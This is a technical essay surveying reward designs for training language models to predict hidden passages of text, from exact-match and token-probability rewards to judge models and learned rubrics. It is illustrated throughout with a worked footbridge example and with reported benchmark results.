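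Gradual introduction helps with hard positions, but a position with many valid answers still has many at the end of training. The method also seems poorly suited to preserving variety, because it increasingly applies exact match to uncertain tokens, where it narrows the policy most, and uses ordinary training, whose logarithmic score preserves the right proportions, mostly on predictable ones.

Later methods still favour high-entropy positions. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) divides a text into chunks and samples one position from each, with higher-entropy positions more likely to be chosen. This spreads the training across the document and still gives lower-entropy positions some chance. The model then predicts several tokens, and the method compares the model's internal representations of the prediction and the original instead of requiring an exact match.

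*LoopRPT* (2026) concerns models that run the same layers several times before predicting a token. It measures entropy after the last loop and keeps the most uncertain tokens in each example. This drops a difficult subtraction if the extra computation has resolved it, but keeps an adjective that could have been any of five. The selection could therefore contain a larger share of tokens with several valid answers than a filter applied before the extra computation. Keeping a fixed fraction of every example adds to the problem, because a story that could be worded many ways contributes the same fraction of its tokens as a proof that could not.

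Xing and colleagues instead train the model to choose the gaps. Its prompt asks for words that the context makes predictable, with an answer "short and as unique as possible". The model earns more for choosing a span that its own attempts usually fail to recover, but nothing if every attempt fails. That last rule is meant to exclude noise. If *p* is the chance that one attempt matches and there are eight attempts, the average reward for choosing the span is

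1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)⁸

This is highest when *p* is about 26%. A hard calculation that the model gets right a quarter of the time is close to that, and so is an adjective with four equally good answers. Only the instruction to prefer unique answers favors the calculation, and the reward doesn't enforce that instruction.

The method still worked well overall. After 2,000 training steps on Wikipedia, the model gained 8.43 points on MMLU-Pro and an average of 10.60 across maths tests. The advantage shrank to 2.35 and 2.81 points after a later stage of reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers.

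A better filter would measure uncertainty twice, before and after reasoning. A position was hard if several independent chains of thought converge on 750, and open if they keep giving different sensible reasons. The builder should run this test on the model before exact-match training, because afterwards its chains may agree on the crack only because training rewarded that answer.

### Turning the gap into multiple choice

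Multiple choice limited the possible answers and also solved a practical problem for Lu and colleagues. Their heavily trained 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on more than 83% of the tasks when it had to write the missing maths steps freely and a language model judged the answers. It often solved the whole problem from the beginning instead of filling the gap.

With three options, most tasks became too easy, because the model could look for flaws in the wrong ones instead of working out the missing steps. With nine, over 70% of the tasks produced both successes and failures. Training on these tasks also improved results on benchmarks that mostly don't use multiple choice. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had stopped improving on the old tasks gained an average of 2.27 points with the new ones added, and lost 0.79 points without them.

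The wrong options, or distractors, can be valid too. Lu and colleagues told GPT-5 to make them plausible and similar in style and length to the original, but incorrect. These instructions are hard to satisfy together in open-ended text, where a very plausible continuation is often an acceptable one. In their cybersecurity example, a test of file names chosen to collide has just failed after creating 61 files. The hidden sentence says that an attacker in a shared directory can stop a victim from creating a file with a known name. One distractor begins by saying that deliberate collisions are a practical mechanism for disruption, which also seems to follow from the test, but a model that chose it would score 0.

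Adding distractors makes it more likely that one of them is also a valid answer. If each distractor has a 2% chance of being valid, a question with two distractors has a 4% chance of having a second good answer, and one with eight has a 15% chance. Lu and colleagues considered GPT-5's questions on maths, code and science good enough to use without further processing. For the noisier web text, they removed questions that the model always answered correctly. This filter would leave in any question with two good answers.

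The same problem occurs in testing. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) examines HellaSwag, a widely used test in which a model picks the one sensible ending to a short passage. If several endings fit, the answer key can mark a plausible choice as wrong. The opposite fault occurs when a model can find the answer from the options alone, for example because the wrong endings contain grammatical errors. A reconstruction task can also have this second fault if a person wrote the target and a model wrote everything else, since the policy may learn to recognise the human sentence.

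Both faults are fairly easy to check for. To find questions with more than one valid answer, the builder can ask careful readers to mark every option that fits the passage, and discard questions where they mark more than one. To find questions that can be answered without the passage, the builder can show a model only the options. With nine options, guessing would be right about 11% of the time, so accuracy well above that means the model is getting the answer from something other than the passage.

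### Three gaps in one paragraph

Suppose a builder wants to hide one part of this paragraph and score the answer by exact match:

> The footbridge used to carry 1,200 people a day, and 450 of them now take the ferry. The other 750 walk to the road bridge. The council closed the footbridge because inspectors found a crack in the deck. Welders will repair it next week, and until then a tall fence blocks the steps.

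The candidates are the number "750", the clause "inspectors had found a crack in the deck" and the adjective "tall".

The number is the best part to hide, provided the model is also shown some text after the gap. Given only "The other", it could reasonably continue with "people" or "passengers". If it is also shown "people walk to the road bridge" and told to give a number, 750 is the only answer that fits the earlier figures. The program should compare values, so that "seven hundred and fifty" counts as correct. It should not use prefix matching here, because some models split numbers into single digits, and "7" would then earn full credit.

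The causal clause has many valid answers if the model sees only the text before it. The next sentence mentions welders, which makes high winds an unlikely cause, but a loose railing or a broken support would still fit, and each can be worded in many ways. Exact match would reject nearly all of these answers. The builder could use multiple choice, with distractors that the welders help rule out, such as a flooded path or a shortage of staff. "A boat had bent a support" could not be a distractor because it is a good answer. If the model has to write the clause itself, the builder needs a score that accepts more than one cause.

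The adjective is the shortest gap and probably the worst. The fence could be tall, metal, temporary or green, and nothing else in the paragraph indicates which word was hidden. Even with a photograph, several descriptions would be true. An entropy filter might well select this position, although reasoning could not identify the original word. The builder should leave "tall" visible.

Hiding only details like "750" would keep the answer key reliable, but the model would learn little about explaining why a council might close a bridge. It would mainly get better at working out what a text already implies.

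## Scoring by the probability of the hidden text

A builder who wants to hide passages with many valid completions, such as the reason a council closed a bridge, can base the reward on the probability that the model gives the hidden text after reasoning about the gap. If the hidden reason is a crack, an answer of "high winds" doesn't lower the reward, because the answer itself isn't scored. But reasoning that favors high winds does lower it, because it makes the hidden text less probable, so false negatives still occur when the reasoning leads to a different valid answer.

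### From a chain of thought to a number

In most of these methods, the model first reads the visible text and writes a chain of thought. A program then removes any answer after the chain, inserts the hidden text there and runs the model once over the whole sequence. This produces a probability for each hidden token, given the visible text, the chain and the hidden tokens before it. This scoring step takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything more.

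The program must join the two pieces at a point where the text always splits into tokens the same way. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the VeriFree method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* and found that training became unstable when they cut the text without regard to token boundaries.

The methods differ in how they turn the token probabilities into one number. In an invented example, the hidden text is "inspectors found a crack" and each word is one token. Without reasoning, the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. A chain about the annual inspection changes these to 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, while a chain about storms changes them to 0.05, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n hidden tokens.

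| Score | Formula | No reasoning | Inspection chain | Storm chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probability (VeriFree) | p₁ × … × pₙ | 0.036 | 0.144 | 0.009 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log pₙ | −3.32 | −1.94 | −4.71 |
| Gain over no reasoning (RLP) | log-probability with the chain − without it | 0 | +1.39 | −1.39 |

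RLP itself scores a single token, so the last row extends its subtraction to all four.

Every score ranks the storm chain below the inspection chain, although high winds would be a good reason too. Average token probability penalizes the storm chain least, because only "inspectors" and "crack" get low probabilities and the chain still gets credit for "found a". But a chain about the width of the river would also get that credit, so the smaller penalty isn't due to high winds being a good answer.

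Some versions divide the log-probability by the number of tokens so that long passages don't dominate training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe NOVER as using the geometric mean of the tokens' perplexities. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so the geometric mean carries the same information as the average log-probability, except that lower values are better.

JEPO scores a whole group of chains together. For G chains, the score is

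log [ (whole-answer probability after chain 1 + … + whole-answer probability after chain G) / G ]

JEPO credits each chain with the group's joint score minus the score the group would have without that chain. If the group contains only the two chains above, the joint score is −2.57. The inspection chain gets −2.57 − (−4.71) = +2.14 and the storm chain gets −2.57 − (−1.94) = −0.63. Under the plain log-probability reward, the same comparison gives +2.77 and −2.77.

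JEPO penalizes a chain by at most log(G/(G − 1)), which is 0.29 for a group of four, however improbable the chain makes the hidden text. A model can therefore use some of its chains for other valid explanations and receive only a small, capped penalty.

### The same average as exact match, with less luck

VeriFree's reward is rarely zero, yet a short calculation shows why it has the same average as exact match. Take one chain z and let the model sample an answer y after it. The average exact-match reward over the possible answers is

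Σ π(y | x, z) × [1 if y = y\*, otherwise 0] = π(y\* | x, z)

where x is the visible text and y\* is the hidden text. Every term except the one for y\* is zero, which leaves VeriFree's reward.

VeriFree's individual rewards vary much less, though. After the storm chain, exact match would give a reward of 1 about once in 111 attempts and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.009 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that their estimate of the training update never varies more than the exact-match estimate.

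The VeriFree paper tested its method on about 61,000 questions from the web, keeping only those with answers of fewer than seven tokens. It compared the method with training that used a separate language model as the judge. On MMLU-Pro, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the judge. For smaller models, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. One reference answer was enough to learn from, and adding equivalent forms of the answer in a maths trial helped only slightly.

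VeriFree favours chains with higher rewards, and it also trains the model to write the hidden text after each chain, with a weight equal to the reward. The storm chain would have a weight of only 0.009. In the usual log-probability version this weight is always 1, so the model learns to write "inspectors found a crack" straight after arguing for high winds. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages poor reasoning. In their example, a chain counts seven apples when the reference answer is six, and the model still learns to write "6" after it.

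*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead reinforces the model's own answer. If the model writes "of high winds" after a chain of thought that also gave the hidden text about the crack a high probability, the reward makes both the chain and the answer more likely. This can reinforce a valid alternative, but it can also reinforce a silly answer at the end of the same chain.

### Fifty tokens

Whole-answer probability shrinks quickly as the hidden text gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.6, the whole passage has a probability of 0.6⁵⁰, or about 8 in a trillion. If a better chain raises every token to 0.7, the passage becomes more than 2,000 times as probable, but the reward rises by less than 0.00000002. The same improvement raises the log-probability by 7.7 and the average token probability by 0.1.

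GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which could magnify such tiny differences. But the standard formula, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives it, adds a small constant to the standard deviation, and rewards of this size could be negligible by comparison. Without the constant, a single chain that scored 2,000 times higher than the seven others would get about the same advantage as one lucky exact match in a group of eight.

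Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without a seven-token limit on the answers. When the reward was the average token probability, the model scored 55.4 on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, it scored 33.5, below the 41.4 it had scored before training. They point out that a long answer is likely to contain at least one very improbable token, which can change the product of the token probabilities tenfold.

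### What the logarithm does on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared most of these rewards under the same conditions. They used two instruction-tuned models, one Llama and one Qwen, each with 3 billion parameters. Two of their datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short maths answers. For these two datasets, they sampled 32 chains per problem and averaged the results of two training runs.

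The table gives their results for Qwen on MATH. "Most probable" means the model takes its most likely token at each step, and "sampled" means it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

| Training | Correct, most probable | Correct, sampled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 |
| Exact match | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Whole-answer probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
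| Average token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

All four rewards do about equally well when the model gives its most probable answer. Sampling instead lowers the log-probability model's score by 12.7 points, the whole-answer model's by about 3 and the exact-match model's by almost nothing. This is probably because log-probability training leaves some probability on other plausible answers, and sampling sometimes draws one of them. Those answers are wrong in a maths problem, but in the bridge sentence they could be high winds and the lorry, and it would be an advantage to sample them.

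This may also explain why Tang and colleagues, who proposed JEPO, had earlier reported weaker results for a plain log-probability reward on MATH. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think the results were weaker because the test used sampled answers.

A policy can also keep its alternatives in separate chains, with each chain settling on one answer. To help detect this, the study also averages the correct answer's probability over 32 chains before taking the logarithm. For the Qwen model trained on whole-answer probability, this lowers the perplexity from 5.85 to about 2.8, so its chains must often have favoured different answers. For the log-probability model, the perplexity falls only from 1.55 to about 1.5, which suggests that each chain already left several answers open.

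JEPO falls between the two. In runs with groups of four, it got 42.6% of sampled answers right on the same test, against 36.4% for log-probability and 48.8% for whole-answer probability. It also beat log-probability on sampled answers in the other three combinations of model and dataset, as expected from a reward that only lightly penalizes a single chain for committing to an answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw no clear advantage for JEPO when the models gave their most probable answers, and concluded that its extra complexity wasn't worth it in their setting. Someone who wants a varied policy might give the sampled results more weight, though two runs per setting is weak evidence.

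We can't tell from the study whether the extra probability went to good alternatives. The program accepted only exact matches, so some of the misses could be the right answer in a different notation, and others could be near misses or nonsense.

### Long answers and vanishing reasoning

The study's two remaining datasets are more like a hidden paragraph. NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long responses. Each has about 50,000 training examples. No program can check these answers, so the study reports how probable the reference answer became. The results below are for Qwen, and the reasoning lengths include a few formatting tokens.

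| Training | NuminaProof: perplexity | NuminaProof: reasoning tokens | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 225.6 | 4.04 | 83.7 |
| Whole-answer probability | 3.27 | 225.2 | 3.66 | 16.6 |
| Average token probability | 2.78 | 10.0 | 2.46 | 15.2 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5.3 | 2.44 | 16.7 |
| JEPO | 2.78 | 14.1 | 2.45 | 16.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 2.77 | 5.0 | 2.44 | 5.0 |

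On the proofs, the model learned nothing from whole-answer probability, as expected from the 50-token calculation. Log-probability worked, but only as well as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to write the reference answer, and by then the model had stopped reasoning. A developer who chose log-probability to teach reasoning about hidden paragraphs could end up with a form of ordinary training that uses more compute.

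The collapse seems to begin with the untrained model, whose longer chains tended to make the reference answer to a given problem less probable. Comparisons within a group therefore favoured shorter chains. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried penalizing the model more strongly for moving away from its starting point, and also tried penalizing short reasoning. Both kept the chains longer but made the reference answers less probable. They also got the model used to answering after a chain before starting reinforcement learning. It then kept 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning on the proofs, but still did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

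Reasoning may have little to add in a long passage, because each hidden token helps to predict the next. Once the model has read "inspectors found a", it can predict "crack" with little help from a chain of thought. The researchers also suggest that a long answer may give the model room for useful computation in its internal layers. More training may help. The researchers report that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches, and that JEPO eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers.

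Unfortunately, the study reports only the probability of the reference for Alpaca and doesn't rate what the trained models wrote. Many Alpaca instructions have several good responses, so the dataset would have been a natural place to check whether log-probability training preserves them.

### Scoring one token at a time

RLP avoids long targets by scoring only the next token. It is also unable to turn into supervised fine-tuning, because it updates the model only through the tokens of the chain and never trains it directly on the hidden text. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, define the reward as

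log p(next token | text so far, chain) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

Here p is the current model and p̄ is a slowly updated copy that predicts the token without reasoning. After each training step, each of the copy's parameters becomes a weighted average of its old value (99.9%) and the current model's value (0.1%). The reward is positive exactly when the current model, given the reasoning chain, assigns the token a higher probability than the copy does.

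Subtracting the baseline has no effect in training on which chains the model learns to prefer, though it might seem to take away credit for text that is easy to predict anyway. RLP compares several chains for the same position and subtracts the same baseline from each, so the baseline cancels when the program subtracts the group average. This leaves a log-probability reward for the chain. The builder can still use the baseline to measure whether reasoning helps at all.

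Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a billion tokens of text, applying the RLP reward to one random token in each document. Its average on maths and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 after ordinary pretraining on the same text. After identical further training, the RLP model scored 42.5 and the ordinary one 39.9. They didn't need to filter for high-entropy tokens, because an easy token gives all the chains of thought similar rewards. So a reward for predicting ordinary text can improve reasoning when the target is short. These tests don't measure whether the model still offers a range of good continuations.

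### How wording can outweigh content

All of these rewards depend on the author's exact words. If most of a passage's tokens reflect its phrasing rather than its content, a chain of thought can increase the reward as much by predicting the style as by working out the content.

Suppose a hidden passage has 20 tokens, of which four carry the content (what happened to the bridge) and 16 carry the wording. One chain leads to the conclusion that the deck was damaged, and raises the probability of each content token from 0.1 to 0.5. Another covers only the style of local newspapers, which use short, formal sentences in the past tense, and raises the probability of each wording token from 0.4 to 0.6. The gains in log-probability are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

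| What the chain improves | Gain in log-probability | Gain in average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Content tokens, 0.1 to 0.5 | 4 × log 5 = 6.44 | (4 × 0.4) / 20 = 0.08 |
| Wording tokens, 0.4 to 0.6 | 16 × log 1.5 = 6.49 | (16 × 0.2) / 20 = 0.16 |

The log-probability reward is about the same for both chains, while average token probability gives the style chain twice the gain. Whole-answer probability also rises by a similar factor for both, since the content chain makes the passage 625 times as probable and the style chain 657 times. If both chains are in the same group, the style chain scores at least as well as the content chain, which worked out what happened. Over many texts, the model can learn to fill its reasoning with remarks about tone and format, which a good writer needs to notice but which don't help explain why a bridge closed.

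The figures are invented, and real chains often help with both, but the pattern should be common because ordinary sentences contain many small words whose probability depends on style. It also complicates the case for averaging. Yu and colleagues prefer the average because the product is too sensitive to synonyms. If the first token of a three-token answer rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product becomes five times as large, but the average only moves from 0.537 to 0.550. That is sensible when the improbable token is an unusual synonym, but it means the average also barely changes when that token is "crack", the one word that matters.

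RLPR has a debiasing step that subtracts the average token probability the model gives the reference answer without reasoning, and sets any negative result to zero. In the 20-token example, the score without reasoning is 0.34. The content chain scores 0.42 and the style chain 0.50, so after the subtraction they get 0.08 and 0.16. The step removes credit for words that were already easy to predict without reasoning, but it leaves all the credit a chain gets from a style cue that makes words easier to predict.

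As in RLP, the same amount is subtracted from every chain in the group, so the subtraction alone doesn't change how they compare. Negative results are then set to zero, which does change the comparison and benefits some valid alternatives. In the four-word example, the storm chain falls from 0.50 to 0.46, so it scores zero instead of −0.04, the same as a chain that made no difference. Without the step, Yu and colleagues' model scored 2.7 points lower on TheoremQA and 2.4 lower on Minerva, a set of technical maths questions.

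A builder could also give more weight to tokens whose probability changes most from chain to chain. If half the chains in a group are like the content chain and half like the style chain, the content tokens vary twice as much as the wording tokens. Weighting each token by that variation would give the two chains the same score under average token probability. This removes the style chain's two-to-one advantage, but it still doesn't favour the chain with the better content. Scoring only the four content tokens would, provided somebody can reliably mark them.

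### The agreement with human labels

The best evidence for average token probability comes from a comparison with human judgements. Yu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question from a general set and a maths set, and asked annotators which were correct. They kept 50 questions per set, each with both correct and incorrect responses. They then measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a reward ranks a correct response above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

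On the general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a language model trained as a judge scored 0.69. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, put RLPR's reward at about 0.90. Even a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave better rewards than the trained judge. The reward was also almost uncorrelated with response length.

The rule-based checker did badly mainly because it rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording. A probability reward can avoid this error because it doesn't use the model's written answer. A chain of reasoning that leads to the right result usually makes the reference more probable, however the model words its own answer. Trained with this reward, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6 with a rule-based reward and 49.4 with VeriFree.

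But the annotators were marking responses to questions with a reference answer, where a response with different content is usually wrong. The test therefore measures how well the reward identifies the right answer when it is worded differently, and even then Gupta and Joshi report that probability rewards give correct paraphrases too little credit. In the bridge example, annotators would accept both the crack and high winds, while the reward would still rank the storm chain below the inspection chain. *DARL*, a follow-up from January 2026, aims to encourage more diverse answers under this kind of reward. The comparison also does not address the style problem, because the annotators judged whether each response was correct and did not compare chains that differed only in how well they predicted the author's wording.

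## Judging meaning or quality instead of wording

Probability rewards score a chain of thought against the author's exact words. Having a language model judge the policy's written answer avoids this. How many valid answers the judge accepts depends on whether an answer must mean the same as the hidden text, be consistent with it, or only match it in quality.

### The same meaning in other words

RLPT, which Li and colleagues developed at Tencent, uses the strictest of these tests. They split web text into sentences, drop the very short ones and use each remaining sentence as a target. The policy gets the text before the target and, for some prompts, the sentence after it. It reasons step by step and marks its prediction, which a judge model scores as 1 or 0. They also used a language model to divide the text into single reasoning steps, but this brought no clear improvement over sentences.

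At first the judge accepted a prediction only if it had exactly the content of the missing sentence. This rejected many good predictions, because sentences range from a single formula to the whole solution to part of a problem, and the policy often wrote several sentences' worth at once. Li and colleagues then showed the judge several sentences of the original, starting at the gap, and told it to accept any prediction that means the same as an opening part of them. This applies the prefix rule from Reinforcement Pre-Training to meaning instead of bytes.

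Suppose the bridge text continues "inspectors found a crack. Welders will repair it next week."

| Prediction | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| a crack turned up during an inspection | 1 | 1 |
| an inspection revealed a crack, which welders will mend next week | 0 | 1 |
| of high winds | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues compare the two rules only in training curves. The strict rule led to limited improvement, while the relaxed rule led to a steadier signal, longer responses and better results on maths problems.

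The next table gives accuracy before and after RLPT on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The "before" models had already gone through a short round of supervised fine-tuning that taught them to follow instructions.

| Model | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after | GPQA-Diamond before | GPQA-Diamond after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 34.7 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 28.3 |
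| Qwen, 4 billion | 59.7 | 64.8 | 31.3 | 39.4 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 64.9 | 68.3 | 45.5 | 47.5 |

These comparisons don't include a model that received ordinary pretraining on the same text, so part of the gain may come from the text itself. The training data also included selected questions and answers for mathematical reasoning. In the version for the July 2026 ACL conference, Li and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.6% in continued pretraining and 3.4% when further training followed.

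There is some evidence that the 4-billion-parameter model didn't become narrower at maths. On the AIME 2024 competition, its chance of solving a problem rose from 20.6% to 27.2% in one attempt, and from 40.3% to 45.3% within eight attempts. But each problem has one correct answer, so the result concerns only different routes to that answer.

RLPT's judge still gives "of high winds" a 0, because its instructions require the same content. More lenient instructions wouldn't be enough, because the judge receives only the prediction and the original continuation. Without the information that a bridge has closed, it can't assess whether high winds would explain the closure. Leniency would also reward vagueness. "Because of a safety problem" is roughly true of the crack, the high winds and the lorry, so if the judge accepted it as a match for all three, that answer would score 1 every time, while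 naming the crack would score 0.5 on average.

### Answers that the same reasoning supports

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* replaces the separate judge with the policy itself. The policy writes several chains of thought for the same prompt. After each chain, a program computes the probability of the answer under review and the probability of the hidden text. The reward, CER for short, combines them:

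CER of answer *a* = Σ π(*a* | chain) × π(target | chain) / Σ π(*a* | chain)

Both sums run over the chains. The result is the target's average probability, weighted toward chains that make answer *a* likely. An answer therefore scores well if the reasoning that leads to it also tends to lead to the target.

In one of the paper's examples, the policy has to count the positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 that end in 3. The reference answer is 14. An answer of 14 gets a CER of 0.752, 13 gets 0.313 and 94 gets 0.00004. The paper attributes the score for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. More likely, 13 gets that score because the chains leading to it contain a small counting slip and still leave 14 fairly probable.

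CER handles paraphrases well. For the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", whose reference answer is "No", the policy wrote 16 answers in 10 different wordings, such as "Quantum physics is not deterministic." All of them received a positive reward, whereas exact match accepts only "No".

The bridge example shows what happens to a valid alternative. Suppose the policy writes one chain about an inspection and one about a storm, and the hidden text is "inspectors found a crack". The probabilities are invented, and the remainder goes to other answers.

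| Answer | Probability after inspection chain | Probability after storm chain | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| inspectors found a crack | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.625 |
| a crack turned up during an inspection | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.625 |
| of high winds | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.167 |
| the river is forty metres wide | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.400 |

The paraphrase scores as high as the target, although it is only a tenth as likely, because the formula divides by the answer's total probability. "Of high winds" scores lowest, even below the nonsense answer, because it depends on the storm chain, which makes the target improbable. Real nonsense usually follows bad reasoning and scores badly too, as 94 did. Still, the formula measures whether the same reasoning by the policy tends to produce both answers, and two good explanations for the same event often come from different reasoning.

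If both chains instead left the three reasons at 50%, 30% and 20%, every answer would get a CER of 0.5. This would not penalize high winds, but the policy would learn nothing from equal rewards.

The paper also proves that CER has the same average as exact match, so a policy that always names the crack again gets the highest average. Training may reach that policy differently, since the program treats each CER score as a fixed number when it computes the update.

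The main experiment trained Qwen models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. The table gives average accuracy over six tests.

| Reward | Qwen, 4 billion parameters | Qwen, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Whole-answer probability (VeriFree) | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| Separate judge model | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 |
| Average of CER and a rule-based checker | 49.0 | 52.5 |

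For the smaller model, CER with 16 chains took 67.4 hours on four GPUs, compared with 45.2 hours for exact match. With four chains, it took 55.6 hours and scored 48.0. All six tests are maths problems or multiple-choice questions, so they don't test how CER treats valid alternative answers.

### As good as the hidden text

A builder can instead treat the hidden text as a standard of quality. The judge reads the visible text, the policy's continuation and the author's, and decides which continuation is better, so "of high winds" can do as well as the crack.

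*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a reward of this type for tasks that no program can check. A judge model compares each response with a fixed reference and gives its confidence that the response would win. The developers convert that confidence into a win rate under the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

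A hidden passage could serve as the reference, although the reference there is not a passage removed from a document. If the judge gives the crack and high winds a strength of 1 each and the river's width 0.05, and the hidden text names the crack, the three answers earn 0.5, 0.5 and about 0.05. High winds, a valid alternative, earns as much as a perfect copy of the hidden text. It would also earn 0.5 if the hidden text named the lorry, provided the judge rated the lorry equally strong.

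Using the judge's confidence as the reward helps when the original is much better than anything the policy can write. In a poetry experiment in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), an untrained 7-billion-parameter model beat the expert's poem only 1.2% of the time, as judged by GPT-5. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, most groups of eight poems would contain no winner, and the policy would learn nothing from them. With confidence scores of 0.02 and 0.06 for two losing poems, it could still learn which was better.

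Comparing two texts may also be more reliable than scoring each one separately. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports steadier training with a pairwise judge than with a conventional reward model, and suggests that the pairwise judge gives fewer extreme scores. That judge learned from human preferences for tasks such as creative writing and summarisation, so the result doesn't directly concern hidden text.

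The judge's instructions can bring the old problems back. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the prompt for a pairwise judge from a baseline. The prompt labels the second response as a high-quality reference, which could bias the judge towards it, and lists style and format among the points to consider. When the reference is a hidden passage, the builder should remove the labels, run each comparison in both orders and tell the judge whether the author's style matters.

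A pairwise reward can also narrow the policy toward answers the judge prefers. Suppose the judge slightly prefers high winds, so that it earns 0.55 and the crack earns 0.50. The usual weak penalty for leaving the starting model gives little more protection than under exact match, so the policy could end up writing only about high winds.

### When the judge prefers the model's text

The hidden text is a useful standard only if the judge can recognise what is good about it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind RLPT, tested this with scientific papers in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed a section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from papers they considered high quality, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged each original section against its replacement, in both orders.

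The judges preferred the model's section to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. Scoring against a rubric, a list of criteria that GPT-5.6 wrote for each section, widened the gap, and the model's version won every time. A policy trained with either judge could beat the hidden text without learning to write like a good scientist. The result is evidence of a flaw in the judges only if the published sections are better, as Li, Jin and colleagues expected.

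A judge may favour its own style, but it may also favour model-written text more generally. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 score stories written for 180 prompts. It gave its own stories an average of 72.4 and the human ones 68.7. Gemini 3 Flash also ranked GPT-5.4 above the human writers when it compared pairs of stories from a smaller set of prompts, which self-preference would not explain. Using a judge from another company therefore may not prevent the human text from losing unfairly.

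### Learning a rubric from expert texts

Li, Jin and colleagues respond by changing the rubric until the judge prefers the experts. Their method, RL-XAR, starts with a prompt for a language model to read the visible part of a paper and write criteria for the missing section. A judge then scores the expert's section and a model's attempt against those criteria. Another model receives the difference in scores and the cases where the expert lost, then revises the prompt to widen the gap. Its instructions are to base the gap on real quality and ignore superficial signs of authorship. A length limit stops it from just adding more criteria.

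They first tried this on 52 sections from 13 papers, using eight papers to revise the prompt and five to check it. On the five held-out papers, the expert's average lead rose from −4.2 to +2.76 points over a few revisions. The initial rubrics listed the paper's claims and results at length, so they rewarded sections that tried to summarise the whole paper. The revised rubrics favoured concise sections that selected material carefully and kept to their purpose.

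The judge no longer compares the policy's output with the hidden section, so a valid explanation that the author didn't choose can still earn full marks. The expert texts shape the prompt that produces the criteria, but the criteria for a new section depend only on the text around it.

They then used the learned rubrics to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,244 missing sections. After one round of training, they learned a new rubric from the model's remaining weaknesses and trained it again. They then learned a third rubric, which they used only for testing. GPT-5.6 gave the scores below, in which the human sections are at 10.

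| | First rubric (used in training) | Second rubric (used in training) | Third rubric (testing only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The model gained 3.2 points on the first rubric and 1.2 on the one it hadn't trained on. The smaller figure is a better guide to the improvement, although even the third rubric came from the same procedure. A score of 11.3 probably means the policy had learned to satisfy that rubric very well, not that its sections had become better than the published ones.

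In a blind comparison on sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18. In a similar experiment with stories, they preferred it 19 times out of 20. The margins are large, but the tests were very small and the judges had designed the method.

The learned criteria may also include the experts' habits. If the published authors write shorter sentences than the model, a criterion that rewards short sentences widens the gap as effectively as one that rewards a clear argument. The instruction to look for real quality discourages this, but the score that guides the revisions doesn't distinguish habits from quality. A general criterion such as economy also helps little in deciding whether a crack or high winds is the better explanation in a particular article.

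### Adding the human text to the group

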